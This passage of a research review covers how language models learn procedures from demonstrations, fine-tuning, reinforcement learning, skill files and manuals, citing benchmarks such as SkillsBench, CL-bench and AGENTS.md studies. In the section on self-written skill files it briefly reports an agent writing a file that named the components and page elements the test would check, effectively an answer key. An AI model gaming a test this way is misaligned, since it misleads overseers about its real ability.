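Most of the benefit carried over to the variants, and for one model it grew. For GPT-5.5, however, the gain in fully completed tasks fell from 25 percentage points to 9, so some of the original gain was probably specific to the recorded cases. The variants also stayed within the same application, so they don't test whether the benefit carries over to new software.

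The quality of the instructions depended on what the recording contained and on which model wrote them. Removing the images, the descriptions of on-screen controls or the key logs lowered GPT-5.5's score by 5 to 11 points. Skill files written by the small Qwen3.5-9B raised GPT-5.5's score by only 1 point, while those GPT-5.5 wrote itself raised it by 10.5. In one task, the agent had to book a table for ten, look up three fallback restaurants and save two favourites. With instructions from two earlier methods, it made the booking but left much of the rest unfinished. It met all eight requirements with the *Work2Skill* file, which included an instruction to deal with the fallbacks before the final confirmation.

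Commercial products now do something similar with a single recording. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced such a feature for Claude in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the user records up to about ten minutes of the screen, clicks, typing and, optionally, spoken commentary. Claude then proposes a skill file, which the user can read before saving and edit later. Anthropic keeps some screenshots but not the video or audio.

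Anthropic advises users to talk as they work, because narration can explain "why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". This fills one gap in a silent recording, which doesn't show why the clerk skipped a taxi fare. But clerks can explain only the decisions they notice making.

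## Does fine-tuning on demonstrations add skills or bring out existing ones?

Fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations mostly brings out abilities that a language model gained in pretraining, a process researchers call elicitation. Larger sets can keep improving the model's mathematics and reasoning. Whether the improvement holds when a task's rules change depends heavily on what the demonstrations contain.

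### Two results from 2023

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 example answers, whereas some developers trained assistants on millions. They used no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

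Crowd workers then compared the new assistant with others on 300 requests. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. They also tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The assistant could hold a conversation although none of its 1,000 training examples contained one. Adding 30 conversations made it much better at this, though so few examples can hardly have taught it how conversations work.

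Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain such results. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for that later training. But many of the test requests were open-ended, such as planning a trip or speculating about alternate history, so good ratings on them are weak evidence that a model can carry out a procedure with a right answer.

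Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that such ratings can be misleading. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, the fine-tuned models did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse.

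The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83%. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, one copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

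Narrower demonstrations worked better. Training on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised the 13-billion-weight model's score on a similar test from 20% to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. Training on the broad collection of conversations instead lowered the score from 20% to 15%. The 6,000 questions probably contained few of the facts in the test, so elicitation may also explain much of the gain. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has.

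### More examples, better mathematics

If fine-tuning only taught a format, scores should stop rising after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples and found that scores kept rising, approximately as a power law:

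P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for the model and task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The law can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. For mathematics, the trend also appeared on a private set of new questions, so leaked test answers probably don't explain it.

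The researchers also trained one copy of the same 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics examples. The LIMA-trained model got 14.7% of GSM8K questions right, and the mathematics-trained model got 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the instructions from LIMA's own evaluation, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time, although most of them were wrong.

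Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes to find out what the extra examples improved. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

Some of what the models learned also carried over to new facts. The researchers collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended and wrote questions that needed one more step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. With the news item in the prompt, the base model got 34% of these right, while a model first trained on older multi-step questions got 71%. Part of this gap was unrelated to combining steps, because the base model was also worse at direct questions about the same events (49% compared with 86%). But the training contained none of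 these events, so the model had learned something more general than the answers.

These results show that a few examples aren't always enough, but not whether the later examples taught the model anything new. Accuracy on a single attempt rises when a model learns a new procedure, but also when it uses an existing one more often. For example, a model may already have a working procedure that it uses on only one attempt in ten, and more examples may make it use that procedure more often.

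### How much information is missing?

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the argument over "knowledge" and "capabilities" with something that researchers can estimate. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

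P is a computer program, and its length is measured in bits. A second quantity, C(T, δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The difference between the two quantities is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, many tasks need only a short program when they would otherwise need a very long one.

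A program that answers 90% of grade-school word problems correctly would presumably be very long if it couldn't use a model, because it would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. With access to a good model, it might only need to supply a prompt.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs of three kinds. The first kind gave the model a prompt with instructions or a few worked examples. The second contained a compressed set of examples and fine-tuned the model on them before it answered any questions. The model itself did the compressing, so text it already predicted well took up little space. The third kind contained an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

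With Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the researchers could reach only 1.1% on GSM8K when they started from random weights. Starting from the pretrained weights, they reached 67.6% with a program of about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes. For the version that the model's developers had trained further as an assistant, the score hardly changed once the program was longer than 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte. Pretraining therefore made a high score possible, and the later training made it much easier to reach. However, the later training included GSM8K's own practice questions, which may explain some of the effect.

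These results contain evidence for both sides of the earlier dispute. None of the pretrained models scored above 30% on GSM8K without adaptation, but a program of just 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the larger Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Zhou and colleagues were impressed by this kind of result. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 150 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long, and far longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Raghavendra and colleagues observed this slow climb. Whether fine-tuning looks superficial depends on the target score, which the original hypothesis did not specify.

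Some models need far more information than this. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model itself at 16 bits per weight, so it would be odd to call the adaptation superficial.

The measured lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. Similarly, the 1.1% from random weights shows only that these methods failed, and another short program might succeed. The length also doesn't include the work of finding the program.

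A short program can also describe something new. A firm's new rule about receipts fits in one sentence, and a model that follows it after reading that sentence has acquired a new procedure in the ordinary sense. In terms of task complexity, the model was missing only a few hundred bits. Task complexity therefore can't separate new skills from old ones, but it estimates how much the model was missing, which is probably more useful to know.

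Evidence from inside the network is harder to interpret. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning changes a model's final layers most and leaves the middle ones fairly stable, which might suggest that it mainly adjusts how the model expresses its answers. But the largest changes were not the most useful ones, at least for mathematics. When they trained adapters in the middle layers alone, one model scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer.

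### When the rules change

A model that scores higher on familiar questions may have learned a rule that works only on those questions. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used an automatic check. They trained the same 11-billion-weight Llama model both ways, with equal computation, then changed the task.

The first task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards, using each card once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. For example, a king, an eight and two threes make 24 under the old rule, as 10 + 8 + 3 + 3. Under the new rule that sum is 27, but (13 − 8 + 3) × 3 works.

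The second task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass commands such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images. To change what the model saw without changing the rules, the researchers also tested it on red cards after training it on black ones, and on other cities after training it on New York.

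The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the tests with new commands, it counts individual steps instead of whole routes.

| Change | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New commands, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New commands, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
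| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Fine-tuning made the model worse on every changed task, and in the navigation task with text it removed almost all of an ability the model already had. Reinforcement learning improved every score, but the gains with new card values were small, and the better of the two models still failed 85% of the time.

The gains also depended on letting the model revise its answers. A checking program responded to each attempt, and the model could then try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of attempts and feedback, reinforcement learning raised the score on the new card values by 6 percentage points, compared with half a percentage point when they allowed only one.

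Reinforcement learning did not succeed without demonstrations either. The "before" model had already had some fine-tuning. When the researchers skipped it in the card game, every run failed because the base model gave long, rambling answers that the checker could not score. After too much fine-tuning, the model kept applying the old rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this. The contrast in the title therefore oversimplifies even the paper's own experiments, which used only one base model.

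### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training data always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt renamed them, for instance as the numbers 1 to 4, both models' success rates fell from over 90% to zero.

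The models could still solve the puzzle. When the researchers gave them prompts with the new command names but scored their moves by the old ones, the models succeeded at least 90% of the time. They were ignoring the part of the prompt that named the commands. That part had never changed in training, so ignoring it had caused no errors. The coffee robot's reliance on the bowl was the same kind of shortcut.

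Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the prompt. They replaced the command names with random words in every training example and stated what each word meant. Success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. In the card game, they varied the values of the jacks, queens and kings in a similar way.

This worked for some new card values but not for those Chu's group had tested. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. Some demonstrations contained only the answer, while others included written reasoning.

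| Training | Original rule | Picture cards count as 5 | Picture cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| With reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| With reasoning, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts taught the model to use the values in the prompt, but it still couldn't calculate with numbers above 10, which it had never practised. Writing out its reasoning largely solved that problem, because the model could try a combination, see that it failed and try another instead of having to find the formula in one step.

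With both changes, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning on most of the tests. The Sokoban results overstate fine-tuning's advantage, because reinforcement learning worked badly for the Llama model even on the original puzzles (43%). On five-card games, Llama did better with reinforcement learning (37%) than with fine-tuning (23%).

The reasoning in the demonstrations that made fine-tuning work came from another model that had practised the tasks, not from a person. The researchers trained that model, Qwen3-8B, on each task by reinforcement learning, collected its solutions and kept the correct ones.

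### Giving fine-tuning as much data

In most comparisons, the model also gets more training data from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each question, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would use one correct answer. The researchers then tested the models on 12 sets of questions on other subjects, such as science, planning and common sense.

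The original model averaged 33.8 out of 100 on these tests, and reinforcement learning raised this to 43.8. The next table gives the averages after fine-tuning on demonstrations from a stronger model (Qwen3-14B), from the model trained with reinforcement learning, or from a mixture of the two.

| Source of demonstrations | One correct answer per question | As many attempts as reinforcement learning used |
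|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from that model, 10% from the stronger one | 38.7 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning on about 39,600 correct attempts, the same number as in reinforcement learning, performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning. It performed equally well only after Hou and colleagues added about 98,600 attempts with wrong answers. They suggest that these attempts helped because they still contain some correct steps. Repeating a smaller set of examples for the same amount of computation worked less well, so the variety of the attempts mattered.

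The attempts varied partly in their methods. A language model labelled them and found 138 ways of solving the problems, many of them rare. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on only the attempts that used common methods. On one of the tests outside mathematics, this model used rare methods 40 times in correct answers, compared with 108 times for a model whose training had included them. This suggests that unusual methods carry over to other subjects, but it doesn't show how much they raise the score.

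Fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning in these experiments, but there is little evidence that it did better. The mixture scored 44.4 and reinforcement learning scored 43.8, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 in each score from the choice of test questions. The researchers did not repeat the training to measure how much results vary between runs. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture was ahead by only 0.1.

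The size of the original gap is also uncertain. One of the 12 tests, MMLU-Pro, offers ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. After training on one answer per question from the stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on it and 0.8% on a closely related test. A model that only lacked the knowledge would have scored higher by guessing, so this one was probably failing to give its answers in a form that the marking program could read. These two tests account for about 70% of the difference between its average score and the average after reinforcement learning. Much of what looks like weaker reasoning may therefore be a formatting problem, which a few examples usually fix.

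Reinforcement learning may also benefit from learning only from certain questions. In the common method that Hou's group used, the model learns from differences between its attempts at the same question, so it learns nothing from questions it always or never solves. Leaving the unsolved questions out of the fine-tuning data improved results outside mathematics as well. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly tries to close the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by filtering the fine-tuning data, but for models that process both images and text.

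### What remains of "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"?

The observation behind the slogan holds up. A model fine-tuned on answers without reasoning, under one fixed set of instructions, tends to learn those instructions as though they were the whole task, as two research groups have now found in the card game. But this result applies to narrow demonstrations, and fine-tuning on varied prompts and written reasoning mostly avoids the problem.

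Reinforcement learning still has one advantage in that it produces suitable examples. The best demonstrations in both replies came from models that had practised the task. In Hou's experiments, the same number of attempts from a stronger model that had not practised these questions scored 7 points lower. Fine-tuning can evidently pass on a skill developed through practice. Whether practice creates abilities that the base model lacked is a separate dispute.

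Neither reply tested demonstrations written by people. Human solutions may resemble the stronger model's in that they come from someone with different habits from the learner's. People also rarely write eight attempts at the same problem. A few thousand human demonstrations may therefore not transfer as well as the best data in these studies.

A firm that fine-tunes a model on its clerk's expense reports can still vary its training examples. If every example has the same threshold for receipts, the model can memorize the number instead of learning to apply the policy. The firm could change the threshold from one example to the next, state it in each prompt and correct the report accordingly. It would also need to record the clerk's intermediate steps, including the matches the clerk tried and rejected.

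## Can a model learn a new procedure from a manual?

A language model can often carry out a new procedure after reading instructions for it, especially when the instructions add a few specific details to skills the model already has. Models do much worse when almost everything they need to know is new to them. Some documents hardly help, including many that programmers write for coding agents.

### What happens when a model reads instructions

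A manual m changes the model's input but not its weights, so the model chooses action a in state s according to π(a | s, m) instead of π(a | s). As the model writes each token, its attention layers can use information from any part of the manual, so a receipt threshold on page 12 can affect how the model handles the fortieth charge on a statement.

When the model does the April report, it has to read the manual again, and it may overlook a rule that it applied correctly in March. For each rule, it has to find the passage, interpret it and apply it at the right moment. If it managed each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would apply any one rule correctly about 86% of the time (0.95³) and get through 20 rules without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

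With skill files, the agent must first decide which instructions to read. The agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and files, initially shows the agent only the name and a one-line description of each skill file. The agent opens the full instructions if they seem relevant, so a vague description can lead it to skip a useful file.

### Civilization and Kalamang

In 2011, S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay built a program that played the strategy game Civilization II with help from the game's official manual. The program started with almost no understanding of English. It learned from the results of simulated games which sentences of the manual fitted the current situation and which actions they recommended. It won more than 78% of its games against the built-in computer player and did clearly better than a version without the manual. But the program still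 had to practice, adjusting its weights as it played, with the manual as a guide.

Language models can use a book without such practice. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could translate Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. The models received material from a linguist's grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Their translations were partly correct, but a person who had studied the same material did better.

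In 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated example sentences from its grammar explanations and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. The models had mostly imitated the examples, as they do after fine-tuning, and had made little use of the rules. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that models can apply grammar rules they have only just read.

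### Skill files written by experts

On average, skill files do not fail in the same way, although most consist mainly of written instructions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested them on 87 tasks selected from 400 submissions and covering eight fields. All but six would take a specialist at least an hour, and an automatic test decides whether the agent has succeeded.

A skill file that contained the answer would invalidate this test. Contributors therefore supplied files from public collections or their own earlier work, and reviewers rejected any that included expected outputs or task-specific numbers. The task instructions never mention the files, so the agent has to notice them.

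In the benchmark's latest version, the researchers tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, and ran each one on every task three times with the files and three times without. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the files to 50.5% with them. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness had the highest score, 67.3% with the files, up from 51.5% without them. The table gives the average pass rates by field, in percent.

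| Field | Without skill files | With skill files | Gain | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0 | 70.8 | 28.8 | 14 |
| Media and content production | 23.3 | 47.4 | 24.1 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5 | 48.4 | 18.9 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 9 |
| Office work | 40.5 | 53.0 | 12.6 | 14 |
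| Software engineering | 37.6 | 49.2 | 11.6 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7 | 55.4 | 9.7 | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the files help most where a field's procedures are rare in pretraining data. The top and bottom of the table fit this explanation, because the web contains far more text about programming than about processing scientific signals. But each field has only 5 to 16 tasks, so a different choice of tasks could easily change the fields' order.

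In one task, agents had to use river measurements to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the skill file, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The file named the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and listed the exact function calls for fitting it. Agents that had the file passed 68.5% of the time. In another task, agents compared hedge funds' holdings using the funds' official filings. No runs passed without a skill file, but 68.5% passed when agents had one that described where to find the filings and how to read them.

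The agents could presumably already fit a distribution and read a table, but they needed to know which distribution and which table to use. In such cases a skill file works much like fine-tuning on a few examples, because it helps the agent apply abilities it already has to the task. The file can be short, and half of all public skill files have instructions of about 1,200 tokens or fewer.

The harness affects how much an agent benefits from skill files. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 42.1% in OpenHands. With them, it passed 61.2% in Claude Code but only 53.1% in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in Google's harness than in OpenHands, although GPT-5.5 did about equally well in OpenHands and OpenAI's harness. The model and files were the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the harness, for example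 from how it presents files or handles tools. The problem was usually not that the agent failed to open the file.

Tasks with short skill files gained the most. When the researchers grouped tasks by the length of their files, the two groups with the shortest files gained 19.0 and 21.5 percentage points, the next group gained 14.5, and the group with the longest gained 0.7. Tasks with one to three files gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. However, these comparisons are between different tasks, and only five tasks were in the longest-file group. Complicated tasks may need long files and also be harder to help with. A better test would be to shorten a long file and run the same task again.

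On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or 4 of the 54 runs in each condition, so chance may explain some of these cases. The logs also contain plausible causes. Some files gave an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, some led the agent away from a better approach it would have chosen itself, and some led it to use a tool it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues recommend that every skill file state when its procedure doesn't apply and give a simpler method to fall back on.

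The overall gain is probably larger than a typical user would get, because the benchmark's skill files averaged 10.1 on the researchers' 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public files in general. The researchers also did not compare the skill files with irrelevant text of the same length, or test the instructions, examples and scripts separately, so the benchmark can't show whether the written rules help more here than they did for Kalamang.

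### Skill files that models write for themselves

If short instructions help so much, a model might benefit from writing its own. Li and colleagues tested this with three agents. In the first session, each agent examined the task and wrote skill files for it without solving it. In the second, the agent started afresh and attempted the task with only those files. The table gives the pass rates in percent.

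| Agent | No skill files | Its own skill files | Expert-written skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents did worse with skill files they wrote themselves than with none. To find out why, the researchers examined a small number of runs, mostly on tasks with extreme differences between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened the files. That explains why the files didn't help, but it leaves much of the drop unexplained, because an unopened file can't mislead the agent. With Claude Code, the two sessions shared a single run, and on one task the agent spent it writing the skill file and never produced an answer.

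When agents did use their files, they sometimes followed mistakes stated confidently in them. In a task to calculate the mass of a scanned object, the agent's file gave the scan's units as millimetres and included a conversion, so the result was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's file included a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens the example.

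The agents' clearest success, on a web-design task, came close to cheating. In the first session, an agent inspected the project and wrote a file naming the faulty components and the page elements the test would check. The file was an answer key for that task and would be of little use on another.

Models can write useful instructions when they have new information to include. In the *Work2Skill* experiments, GPT-5.5 got that information from recordings of people at work, and it couldn't overlook the finished instructions because they were part of its prompt. A model that writes a manual from memory has no new information to include, and it can introduce errors.

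### When nearly everything is new

Agents in SkillsBench could combine a file with extensive general knowledge. CL-bench, a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, is designed to let models rely on that knowledge as little as possible. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts prepare 500 sets of reading material and 1,899 tasks based on them. Each set, with its tasks and marking criteria, took an expert about 20 hours to prepare.

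The experts produced material absent from pretraining in three ways. They invented some of it, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. They altered real documents, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions. And they used very recent or obscure sources, such as the manual of a newly released product. When the researchers withheld the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

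The table shows the average percentage of tasks that ten leading models solved in each of the four categories in February 2026, along with the score of the best model, GPT-5.1.

| Category | Example | Tasks | Ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Decide a case under invented laws | 663 | 18 | 25 |
| Rule systems | Analyse a position in a new game | 566 | 17 | 24 |
| Procedures | Troubleshoot a product from its manual | 471 | 19 | 24 |
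| Discovery and simulation | Find the law behind experimental data | 199 | 12 | 18 |

The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%. Procedures were no harder than invented facts or rules. Models had the most trouble when they had to work out a rule from data instead of reading it.

These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. If a model met each criterion independently with probability q, it would solve about q^16.6 of the tasks, so a score of 17.2% would correspond to q ≈ 0.90. The true share of criteria met is probably lower, since mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, but a model can still score low on CL-bench when its answers are mostly right. A language model, GPT-5.1, marks the answers. It was right more than 90% of the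 time in a check of 100 answers, but a single mistaken "no" is enough to fail a task.

Strict marking makes sense for procedures, where one missing step can spoil the result. In one task, a user of a drone delivery system asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and wants to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. The model has the system's documentation and must refuse, then write a safe alternative. Gemini 3 Pro refused, but its alternative left out the command that requests permission to use the airspace, which the documentation required, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria.

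Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in failed answers, many of which contained several kinds. Depending on the model, 55 to 66% of failed answers ignored something relevant in the material, and 60 to 66% used the material incorrectly. Models with higher scores tended to ignore less, but they misused the material about as often as the others. As their general ability increases, models therefore seem to improve more at finding the right passage than at applying it. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and every model did worse on longer inputs.

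Results also varied widely within the categories. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks about applying legal provisions and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks about new mathematical systems. Models did much worse on legal tasks that required weighing evidence and giving advice. Applying an expense policy is mostly like applying regulations, since the clerk looks up a rule and applies it to a charge, but judging the two identical taxi fares is more like giving advice.

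Hidden marking criteria do not seem to be the main obstacle. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 requirements from the benchmark and traced 95.5% of them to the task or the material, usually to an explicit statement. It also found that twelve existing methods for helping models use such material did little better than putting all of it in the prompt.

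The best published result that *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) cites, as of October 2026, is 28.1%, from a method called PSCI. PSCI has the model list the requirements for a good answer, write an answer, search it for faults and repair them. It also gives the model sample marking criteria, so part of its advantage may come from showing the model what markers look for. PSCI used GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, and scored only 4.4 percentage points above GPT-5.1 alone. The result therefore shows what a better method can add, but not how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

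### Why project guides do little for coding agents

Programmers often write a guide for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent receives at the start of every task. It usually contains an overview of the project, the commands for building and testing it, and style rules. More than 60,000 public software projects have one, and the companies that make coding agents recommend them.

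Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such guides help agents fix bugs and add features. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written guides. They also had the agents write their own guides.

Compared with having no guide, the generated guides lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while the developers' guides raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' guides did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated guides also raised the cost of the agents' work by 20 to 23%.

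According to their logs, the agents followed the guides' instructions, and so explored, tested and reasoned more, but this extra work didn't solve more tasks. The overviews didn't help, presumably because an agent can look through a project's folders itself. The guides may also have had little to add to the task descriptions. For the less well-known projects, the researchers had an agent rewrite each task with a precise description of the expected behaviour, which real requests often lack.

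A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026), looked more closely at the failures. It gave Claude Code and Codex up to 17 tasks from three projects, with either no guide, the full guide in the prompt, or a set of pages the agents could look up when needed. For two of the projects, these pages contained at least ten times as much text as the guide. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

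| Agent | No guide | Guide in the prompt | Pages to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 56.9 | 52.9 |

The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit. By Khatri's own estimate, it would have missed even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time. Its account of why agents failed is more useful. In the attempts that came closest to passing, the agents usually weren't missing a fact about the project. On one task, an agent implemented all of a difficult optimisation but introduced a subtle bug. On another, an agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried, when the code should have renewed the login token before it expired. General advice about the project would not have prevented either mistake.

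One guide did seem to save time. It included a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes to run. Without this warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task. It did so 2.4 times with the guide in its prompt and 1.7 times with pages to look up, and it finished about 24% sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving, but the explanation is plausible because an agent without the warning can discover that the tests are slow only by waiting for them.

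Pass rates may also not measure everything these guides are meant to do. A rule about documentation or code structure won't help an agent pass a test, but it could make the code more acceptable to maintainers. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise consider guides useful for unusual coding practices, and advise developers to include only requirements that the project's ordinary documentation doesn't cover.

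### What a useful document contains

The most helpful documents contain specific information that the agent needs and can't easily discover. An agent can't tell from river measurements which distribution a government agency uses, so naming it made a large difference. Describing a project's folder structure didn't help, because the agent could inspect the folders itself. Li and colleagues found similar details in the skill files for the ten tasks that gained most from them: the right data source and its peculiarities, the exact output format, or a condition that any correct answer must satisfy. Some files also included a working script with tested settings, so the agent didn't have to write a program from a description.

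Some of these details helped the agents because the automatic test checked for them, so the results slightly overstate how well a skill file teaches a procedure. But finance departments also reject reports in the wrong format, and a new clerk would have to learn the right one.

A document helps less when the model has the facts but executes the procedure badly, as in the near misses on the coding tasks. The model may apply a clear rule in the wrong place or leave out a step. Even an agent that always opened the right page would avoid only some of the errors in CL-bench, because most of the failed answers misused material that was already in the input.

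Besides thresholds and approvers' names, a good expense manual for an agent would therefore give the layout of the finished report and the largest difference, in cents, between a charge and its receipt that exchange rates can explain. It could include a script for matching charges to receipts, with instructions for when it finds no match. It wouldn't need to explain what a receipt is or why companies reconcile their accounts. If the Kalamang result applies to office work, the manual should also include worked examples, such as two pairs of identical taxi fares, one a double charge and the other a return trip.

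## Can a model that explains a procedure also carry it out?

Language models can often state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. They can also reach a right answer by one method and describe another. A correct explanation is therefore weaker evidence of skill in a model than in a person, though the gap seems smaller in larger and newer models.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Exams can measure people's understanding partly because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can say that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can nearly always recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can explain a concept can also apply it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

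Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Each model then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write a new example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The researchers counted only the concepts that the model had defined correctly.

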